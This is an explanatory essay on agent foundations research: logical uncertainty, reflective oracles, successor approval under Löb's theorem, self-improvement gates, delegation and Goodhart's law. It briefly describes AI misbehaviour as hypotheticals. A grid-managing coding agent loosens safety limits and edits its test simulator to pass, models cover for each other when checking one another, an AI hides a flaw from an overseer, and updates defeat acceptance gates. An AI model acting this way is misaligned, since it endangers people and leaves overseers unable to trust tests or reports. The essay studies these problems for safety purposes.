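With a theory of logical counterfactuals, designers could work out what an agent should expect from an action it never takes. Benson-Tilsen, in *Desiderata for decision theory*, imagines an agent that believes taking the $10 would lead to bees, so it never takes the $10 and never finds out that there are no bees. The usual solution is to make agents explore, but an agent should not try an action that might be catastrophic just to see what happens.

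The theory would also have to specify how similar two agents must be before one should treat the other's choice as tied to its own. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent has complete control over an exact copy of itself, and that this control falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they do not know how to calculate the degree of control. The answer matters to a developer choosing one AI system to check another, because two models that share most of their training may be similar enough to cover for each other.

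Benson-Tilsen thinks it is plausible that people can build safe and capable AI without a deeper theory, because they could use their own judgement, with AI assistance, to settle such questions as they arise. Benson-Tilsen still favours working on the theory, since the work may take a long time and is hard to speed up. Some of it, such as how to reason in worlds with time travel, looks safe to leave to later systems.

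Soares and Fallenstein give a reason not to rely entirely on agents to correct their own decision theory. An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and is about to meet a copy of itself will, if it can, first rewrite itself to cooperate. But it does this only for predictions that have not yet been made. If a blackmailer has already stolen its original code and is using it to predict the agent, the agent regards the stolen copy's behaviour as independent of its own. It therefore sees no benefit in becoming an agent that refuses to pay, and may even pay to avoid the change. An agent that starts with CDT can thus improve itself without ever correcting this flaw.

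They also consider asking the system to work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time to think, but this is circular in the way that Dai's commenter pointed out. Tests suggest that language models will know enough about the theories. A model's preference among the theories is more worrying, because it can change with the wording of a prompt or a short course of training. A system asked to choose the right theory might therefore only report the one its training happened to favour.

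## How can an agent form beliefs about what it cannot compute?

An agent that tries to predict another program, or its own later choices, needs beliefs about the result of a calculation it has not carried out. Logic fixes the result, so the agent's uncertainty is about mathematics rather than the state of the world. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory cannot represent it.

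You can know a computer's program and still be unsure what digit it will print. If the digit depends on a coin toss you did not see, you have to look at the coin. But if the program prints the 87,653rd digit of π, you can find the answer just by calculating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this digit to show that the laws of probability don't allow this second kind of uncertainty. Before calculating, the sensible probability that the digit is a 7 is 1/10. But by the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because in logic a true statement follows from anything. You must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, then by the same argument you must be just as sure that it isn't.

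### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction represents beliefs as market prices. Every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means 10% confidence that the statement is true. Each day, a theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements, and programs called traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if it has unlimited possible profits but limited possible losses. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

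Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day, each worth $1 if the statement is true. If the proof appears on the tenth day, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, it pays 50 cents a day for something worth $1, and its profit grows forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is provable alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10, because at least one of the two statements is true.

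Some statements are about the market's own prices, such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". At 40 cents this statement is true and traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

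"Logical Induction" proves that a program can run a market that no efficient trader can exploit. The program lists all the efficient traders, gives each a range of budgets, and adds them together into one combined trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and these prices prevent that.

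Many good properties follow, usually because a market without them would hand somebody a profit:

- Prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. *Market Logic I* points out that this depends on letting traders bet on every combination of statements that "and", "or" and "not" can form, which builds classical logic into the market.
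- The market learns frequencies. If it priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for ever larger n, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out $1 one time in ten, gaining 5 cents on average. The price has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient trader can predict the digits better than that.
- The market can run ahead of proof. Suppose a short program prints one new theorem a day, and the proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. On day n the nth proof is still far away, but the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

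### No promises at any finite time

All of these guarantees concern the long run. A market that meets the criterion would still meet it if we replaced its first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can take a statement and calculate a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of $1 if the statement is a theorem. Such a program would let us decide whether any given statement is provable, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

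The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it has to simulate a growing number of traders and then search for prices they cannot exploit. Nobody can direct it to concentrate on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues compared it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor of the 1960s, which considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives simpler programs more weight. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, but practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones follow the same pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a small market of fast traders in a limited domain, and left whether this would work as an open question for experiments.

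Logical induction also does not settle what an agent should expect to happen if its program gave an output other than the one it actually gives. A statement's market price goes to zero once the statement is found to be false, and nothing then guarantees sensible beliefs about what would follow if it were true.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has the narrower goal of estimating how a particular program behaves from its code, with less computation than running it on many inputs would take. The main use would be to assess rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

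An overview by one of ARC's researchers illustrates the idea with prime factors. Suppose you give each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and you want to estimate the average score. You check 1,000 numbers, and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling treats the remaining numbers as similar to the ones you checked, so it estimates the average at 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the heuristic assumption that scores are +1 half the time and unrelated to one another. Under that assumption, the scores you checked are no evidence about the rest, which are expected to average zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

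The second estimate is closer to the truth here, but only because the assumption is a good one. The overview lists the independence of the scores as unproved, but notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI system Claude have since proved the hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The total therefore stays about as small as independent scores would make it. ARC does not claim that such assumptions always hold. Its "no-coincidence principle" is the conjecture that whenever a heuristic estimate fails badly, there is a structural reason that somebody could state and use to correct the estimate.

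For neural networks, the method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's summary statistics, such as the mean and spread, from those of the layer before. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the same group, shows in theory and in experiments that this is more efficient than sampling for a simple type of network with wide layers and random weights.

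A network with random weights has not been trained, so it contains no learned structure and no hidden goals. Extending the method to trained networks requires finding the structure that training has added, and progress on this is much slower. According to the overview, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of correcting an estimate in this way, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Reading the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms.

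*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives one reason for optimism. A method for finding explanations has to balance storing facts separately against compressing them into a theory. Surprisingly, a simple training procedure can do this, as the training of language models shows. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet and plans to spend six months advancing it.

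### Two agents that try to predict each other

A different problem arises when the world contains the agent itself and others trying to predict it. Bayesian learning has good guarantees if the agent gives some probability to the true hypothesis, an assumption called realizability. Game theorists say that players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if each player gives some probability to the way the others actually play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players with such beliefs learn to predict one another in a repeated game and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

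This assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose an AI system hides a flaw in one of two files, and an overseer has time to check only one. If each runs the other's program to see which file it will pick, the overseer simulates the AI system simulating the overseer, and the calculation never ends.

If each player instead spreads its beliefs over all computable strategies, no program can find its best reply in general, because it would have to weigh the predictions of every program, including programs that never finish. The best reply is then not a computable strategy, so the other player has given it no probability. Adding it to the list of strategies doesn't help, because the best reply to the longer list is even harder to compute. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that ideal predictors have the same problem even with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers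 questions no program can, if the oracle's answers are deterministic.

Some small sets of strategies contain a best reply to whatever mixture of those strategies a player expects. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of all the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. But players who consider only these strategies could not learn to predict anyone who used a different one.

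#### The program that does the opposite

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p, no if it is below p, and possibly a random answer if it is exactly p.

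The hardest case is a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returns yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then r = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
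- If 1 − r is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then r = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If r = 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

The oracle can therefore answer this question consistently by tossing a coin. The proof that one oracle can answer every such question consistently uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem that Nash used to show that equilibria exist.

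In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, completing work that began in 2016. They construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and a best reply to any reasonable beliefs about the set. Earlier impossibility theorems do not apply because they require every strategy that randomises to have a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves the original makes fairly often. In the game with the two files, players who care little about later rounds learn to choose roughly at random, as the equilibrium requires.

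Players who do not know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist, may explore too little if they always play the best reply to their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues have each player pick a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then pick again. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best available approaches 1.

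Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that approach the right answers, but with no way to tell how close they are. A bigger weakness is that all the players have to use the same oracle, even though there are many and they can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify assuming a shared oracle for separate agents, though the assumption makes sense for one agent predicting itself.

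#### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses cover the whole universe, including the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions too. It can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, much as evidential decision theory recommends, and can cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents settle into a new type of equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. With a reflective oracle, the agents can include all computable universes among their hypotheses and still give some probability to the true one.

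They also propose measuring two agents' similarity by how much shorter a joint description of their programs is than two separate ones. Because simpler universes get more weight, an agent of this kind expects from the start that others will resemble it to some degree. The measure is a candidate answer to how similar two agents must be before one treats the other's choice as tied to its own. However, no program can calculate the length of the shortest description, so comparing two real models would require an approximation.

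Kusum shows that reflective oracles also help when an agent understands only part of its world. Suppose that in a long string of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn that the even bits repeat. With a reflective oracle, one of the predictor's hypotheses can use the rule for the even bits and copy the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. If the rule takes 100 bits to state, the predictor's total score can fall behind that hypothesis by at most 100 bits plus a constant. Each time the predictor gives an even bit only a 50% chance of repeating, it falls behind by one bit, so it can do this only about 100 times, plus the constant, before it learns the rule.

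### Deciding by the worst case

A hypothesis that describes only part of the world is compatible with many probability distributions. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, each of the agent's hypotheses is a set of such distributions. The agent calculates each plan's expected utility under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest result. The true distribution only has to be in the set, so the agent can learn about part of its world without fully modelling the rest, such as a more capable AI system.

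*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates the approach with bets on two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. A single probability cannot explain this, since by symmetry the chance of red in the second urn would also be 50%.

Suppose an agent believes only that the chance of red in the second urn is between 30% and 70%. A ticket for either colour costs $40 and pays $100 if that colour comes up. The expected gains are:

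| | If red has a 30% chance | If red has a 70% chance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy the red ticket** | −$10 | $30 | −$10 |
| **Buy the black ticket** | $30 | −$10 | −$10 |
| **Buy both** | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| **Buy neither** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent refuses either ticket alone but buys both together. An agent that put the chance of red at 50% would expect to gain $10 from each ticket and would buy either one.

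The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets in 2010 to argue that rational beliefs should be precise. If somebody offers the tickets one after the other, an agent that considers each offer separately turns both down and misses a guaranteed $20. An agent that knows both offers are coming can plan to buy both, so foresight helps here as it does for agents with incomplete preferences. An agent that is unsure about the second offer may still refuse the first.

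To keep an agent to its plan, infra-Bayesianism also adds a number, called an offset, to each distribution (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Roughly, the offset records the reward the plan would have received in situations the agent has since ruled out, so that those situations still affect its choices. The paper reports that infra-Bayesian agents beat ordinary reinforcement learning on worst-case performance, which is what they are designed to optimise.

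Another objection is that the worst case can be far too pessimistic. If the agent allowed any chance of red from 0% to 100%, it would refuse a single ticket at any price. With a narrower set it would accept more bets, but the set might exclude the true probability, which is the problem the theory was meant to solve. The guarantees are correspondingly modest. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner only has to do about as well as the worst case of the true hypothesis, which is easier than matching the best choice in hindsight. If the urn gave red 70% of the time, an agent whose only hypothesis was the 30–70% range could meet this standard while passing up $30 a draw.

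### Which beliefs should an updateless agent go back to?

An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the plan that looked best before it learned anything. With a coin, it is clear what the agent believed before the toss. A variant of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. The predictor asks for the $100 if the digit is even, and the $10,000 reward is available only if it is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of 50%, so a policy of paying looks as good as it did before the coin toss. An agent that has calculated the digit and found it even needs some earlier set of beliefs by which to judge the policy, which researchers call a logical prior.

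Logical induction does not identify a moment when the agent's beliefs are sensible but the digit is still unknown. Once the market has run for long enough, its prices reveal the digit, but its early prices can be arbitrary. If an early price happened to put the chance of "even" at 99.5%, the agent would expect to lose $49.50 on average by paying, and would refuse for no good reason. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing the right moment, and there may be no single moment that works for all the facts that bear on a decision.

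Two other gaps matter more directly for oversight. The first is the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty with guarantees that hold after a limited amount of computation. Suppose an AI system writes a program that is too long for its overseers to check in full. If they had trustworthy probabilities for claims such as "this program never sends data to an outside server", they could spend their time checking the claims most likely to be false. The second is the lack of a version of ARC's method that works on trained networks. It would give overseers similar estimates for the AI system itself, including for failures that nobody has yet seen.

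The other missing result is a solution to the grain of truth problem for agents that have limited computing power and do not share an oracle, such as an overseer and an AI system that models the overseer. A solution could show how often the overseer should check at random, and how much more often if the AI system can predict the overseer better than the overseer can predict it.

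## When is it rational to trust a more capable agent?

When people give a task to an AI system that is better at it than they are, they can't check each of its choices in advance. If they could, they would have little need for the system. An AI system faces the same problem when it decides whether to build or approve a more capable successor. Soares and Fallenstein call reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

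AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so approving their successors has become a practical problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an AI agent proposes a change to its own code, instructions or trained weights, and an automated gate, which may be a set of tests or a second model, accepts or rejects it. Some coding agents already rewrite themselves and keep the versions that do best on programming benchmarks, although *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) reports that a high score can be a poor guide to how much a version will go on to improve. An update may also change the part of the system that picks later updates, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that developers then have to recheck their earlier guarantees.

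### Löb's theorem and the successor

The problem is clearest for an agent that acts only on proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Let T be the formal system in which such an agent searches for proofs, and let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem, which made an agent turn down the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, can be written in symbols close to those in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020):

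If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

Here ⊢ means "proves" and → means "implies". So T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if T can prove P itself. The proof of this result uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose T proves L. By checking that proof, T can also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives P, so T proves P.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
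3. We assumed that T proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Combined with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then P is true", which is L.
4. So T proves L and, by step 1, T proves P.

The theorem can help programs that read each other's code to cooperate, but here it blocks the most natural argument for trust. Suppose an AI agent runs a power station and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. A person might argue that T proves only true things, so whatever the successor does will be safe. To accept this argument, the agent needs T to prove the following for every action b:

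□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

By Löb's theorem, the agent's theory T can prove the statement "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" only if T can prove that b is safe. If T could prove this statement for every action, it would also prove that draining the cooling water is safe. If T is sound, the agent therefore cannot approve the successor on these grounds. The agent can still approve a successor whose possible actions it has checked one by one, but that successor is limited to actions the agent has already worked out.

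Requiring only that the successor's system be free of contradictions doesn't help. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each agent in a chain must prove that the next one's system is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every action safe. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies that a system able to prove its own consistency can also prove that 0 = 1. In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor attributes the problem to the agent's search for a fixed-length proof that all future proofs, however long, can be trusted.

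### Partial ways out

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose T₁ is a system T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but the chain ends after ten generations. Each new agent also has to reason from fewer assumptions than the one before, even if it is faster and better informed.

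The successor could instead keep the full system but give up control. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the original agent needs to approve only particular conclusions. An agent that modifies itself could do this by putting parts of its code off limits. The drawback is that the original agent stays in charge of every action, which limits how much the successor can do.

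A third approach is to weaken the logic until the proof of Löb's theorem fails. Step 1 of that proof assumes that whenever T proves something, it can also prove that it has done so. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops the corresponding principle for beliefs, so its agents do not always know what they believe. That is realistic for people, but a program that stores its proofs can look them up, and it is odd to make an agent trustworthy by forbidding it to look.

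#### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99% confident that "if my successor's system proves action b safe, then b is safe" because it doubts that the system would ever prove a dangerous action safe. That confidence doesn't force it to think that b is safe. The theorem still affects probabilistic agents, since it keeps them from crossing the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem.

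*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this idea by defining trust between agents: one agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when it has the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties are not motivated to change them. The paper's results concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which comes in two versions.

The newer version chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting its own code, an equally good policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. But this agent has settled every future choice in advance, so it is not really trusting anyone.

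The older version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent's choices poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it presses red this time too. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose whole policies. Demski and colleagues assume that such problems don't arise, and they let each self-modification change only one response. Under these restrictions, they prove that the agent does not prefer to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule it will use to choose later, not what it will choose.

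The proof needs another strong assumption, that the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An agent with limited computing power can't do this in general.

Logical induction, which models beliefs about unfinished calculations as market prices, might replace that assumption with something realistic. One difficulty is that on any given day it assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement that lists all those probabilities is longer than any of those statements. An updateless agent needs probabilities for the belief states it might later be in, but the statements describing those states are too long to have been assigned any. Sam Eisenstat has a construction that supplies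 these probabilities, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a good tiling theorem will follow.

In *seeking collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the proof-based approach because the solutions needed for the probabilistic one are less suspicious. A commenter asks why full self-improvement matters, when developers could keep the learning algorithm fixed and let the AI it produces become very powerful. Demski replies that unless people understand what the algorithm produces, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Keeping the algorithm fixed is still a sensible precaution, but it doesn't settle whether people should trust the result. Neither would a tiling theorem, because an agent with bad goals can be as stable as one with good goals.

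### What an automated gate can guarantee

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always finishes running can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, whatever logic or statistics it uses. Given any gate, they construct an update that first runs the gate on itself. The update then fails at its task if the gate accepted it and succeeds if the gate rejected it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes such an update harder to find, but the update still exists.

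A gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad one but misses infinitely many good ones. We can infer little from these worst-case results about how often a gate will go wrong on ordinary updates, and they do not cover gates that consult a person.

The guarantees return if they cover only the score in the gate's tests, and the gate tests a limited number of updates under a time limit. But that score can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first version of a system solves all of them, but too slowly to count. The second version solves one quickly and eight slowly, and fails the last. The score rises from 0 to 1, so the gate accepts the update, although the system can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the system can solve only five tasks, even though nobody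 was trying to fool the gate. Occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such losses can grow if the agent proposing the updates adapts to the retest schedule.

### When should a person delegate?

People who delegate rarely have proof that the agent will choose well. They use financial advisers, for example, because the advice is worth more than the fee. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off for a principal who is unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how far its values differ from hers, and which options and problems it has access to (its "reach").

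Delegating every possible decision requires a great deal of trust. Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values. Kevin Dorst and other philosophers proved in 2021 that she should be willing to delegate any decision exactly when she "totally trusts" the agent. This means that for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is her own expectation. To see why this is necessary, suppose that on learning that the agent expects an investment to return at least $100, she would expect only $80. Then she should not let it choose between the investment and a certain $100. Each time it chose the investment, she would expect to lose $20.

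Herrmann and colleagues prove that when an agent's values, as well as its beliefs, may differ from a person's, she should delegate every decision to it only if learning exactly what it believes and wants would lead her to rank the options as it does. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough.

Delegating a narrow task requires much less trust. Suppose Alice gives rain a 50% chance, while an underconfident agent gives it 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. Alice will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she can let the agent decide whether to buy it. At 50 cents, she expects no gain from deciding herself, but the agent would buy only when it is going to rain, earning her 25 cents on average. At 90 cents, neither would buy. Whatever the price, delegating this bet never leaves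 her worse off than deciding herself. Yet if she learned that the agent's estimate was 60%, she would know that it was going to rain and would pay 90 cents, while the agent would still refuse.

#### A worked example

Herrmann and colleagues' main example shows how a better-informed agent can still be a bad choice. A box contains −$5, $3 or $8, each equally likely, and somebody has to decide whether to open it for Alice. She expects to gain $2 on average, so left to herself she always opens it. The agent first learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. But it may also value opening the box at $4 more, or $3 less, than Alice does. Her average gains are:

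| Who decides | When the box gets opened | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Always | $2.00 |
| **Agent with her values** | Unless only −$5 and $3 are left | $2.33 |
| **Agent that adds $4** | Always | $2.00 |
| **Agent that subtracts $3** | Only if −$5 is ruled out | $1.83 |

If the two biases are equally likely, delegating is worth about $1.92, so Alice should decide for herself. If the agent might also share her values, she should delegate once the chance of that reaches 20%. A bias matters only if it is large enough to change a decision, so an agent that added less than $1, or subtracted less than $1.50, would make the same choices as an unbiased one.

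The options an agent can reach can matter more than its accuracy or its values. In another of their examples, Alice has access to three boxes with average contents of $2, $0 and −$1.67. She leaves the third closed, which counts as $0, so her average gain is about $0.67 per box. An agent with the same beliefs and values can also reach two boxes worth $2.50 and $5 on average, which raises her average to $1.90. It could charge her a dollar per box and she would still come out ahead. But if the agent can also reach a sixth box that costs Alice $20, and opens it for reasons of its own, her average falls to −$1.75 even without a fee.

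Alice may have no good way to estimate the quantities in the model for a highly capable AI system. She can learn from experience when mistakes do little harm, as Herrmann and colleagues suggest, but not when a single mistake would be a disaster. Reach is especially hard to judge, because a capable agent will have some options that she has never thought of.

### Goodhart's law

A developer who can't list an agent's options may try to control it through its objective. The objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let U(a) be the true value of an option a, P(a) its value under the proxy, and a* the option with the highest P among those the agent considers. As the agent considers more options, P(a*) never falls, but U(a*) may rise more slowly or fall.

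Suppose the true value U and the proxy value P are equal, and between 0 and 10, for all but one option in a million. The exceptions are loopholes, with a proxy value of 100 and a true value of −100. An agent that looks at 1,000 random options has a 0.1% chance of finding a loophole, and its choice has an average true value of about 9.9. An agent that looks at ten million will almost certainly find a loophole and choose it, which gives a true value of −100. Both agents use the same proxy, and tests on random options would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

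David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail:

- In regressional failure, the proxy is the true value plus random error, so the highest-scoring option probably owes part of its score to luck.
- In extremal failure, the proxy works in the usual range but not at the extremes that a strong optimiser reaches.
- In causal failure, the proxy goes along with the goal but does not produce it, so raising the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
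- In adversarial failure, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs an electricity grid and whose reward falls as outages increase. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely. It also edits the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes.

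### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Developers can close any loophole they know about. Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information about the designer's true preferences an objective must contain to be safe against a highly capable agent without such repairs. Their agent knows how the world works and picks whatever policy scores best on that objective.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between the performance of two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained network and has no knowledge of the world or of what people want, so it falls over and does little harm. The second is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen objective. It has the knowledge to rearrange the world and does so without regard to what people value.

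Suppose true rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let s be the threshold, and let u be a number slightly above the average true reward that comes from perfectly pursuing the best objective chosen without any knowledge of people's preferences. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. The main theorem says that a safe objective must contain at least

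(1/p) × [s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))]

bits. The bracket reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a million is possible, the designer has to identify about a million safe ones before expecting to hit one that the agent can reach.

With s = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than the text of most novels. With p = one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic values are far more extreme. They suggest that describing one safe future for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a designer would need millions or billions of such descriptions. These figures don't come from the theorem and nobody has measured them, so how alarming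 the theorem is depends on estimates.

It also depends on several assumptions. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The true rewards carry no information about which outcomes are possible. Most importantly, each outcome's reward is independent of all the others, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives the agent no information about a nearly identical one.

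Real preferences, however, can cover a vast number of futures in a few words, as "Don't cause a blackout" does. A second theorem therefore sorts outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could be as small as before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for small groups. But if people's preferences divide the future into a few large groups, a capable agent can nearly always reach any of them, and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on how well an objective can generalise, which the theorems assume without explaining.

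A third result supports limiting what the agent can do. The agent still pursues the proxy, but the designer penalises it for straying from harmless default behaviour, much as developers penalise a language model for straying from its starting point. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than the default, as long as some of the default policies would turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem gives no method for finding a suitable strength, and too much optimisation leads back to catastrophe.

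### Towards a usable test

The results on successors and on delegation both give exact conditions for trust, but these conditions refer to things that nobody can check in a real AI system, such as the value of a choice it has not yet made. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski's current project is to find a condition for reasoners with limited computing power. The project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and aims to work out when the first should trust the second.

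For automated gates, the open question is which restrictions restore which guarantees. Moser and colleagues suggest studying gates that have more computing power than the agent proposing the updates, and allowing only kinds of updates whose effects a program can always determine. For objectives, Marklund and colleagues ask when people can avert catastrophe by correcting the objective as the agent works. They also ask when a model that has stopped learning is safe, since it may behave as though it were pursuing an objective even if its code specifies none.

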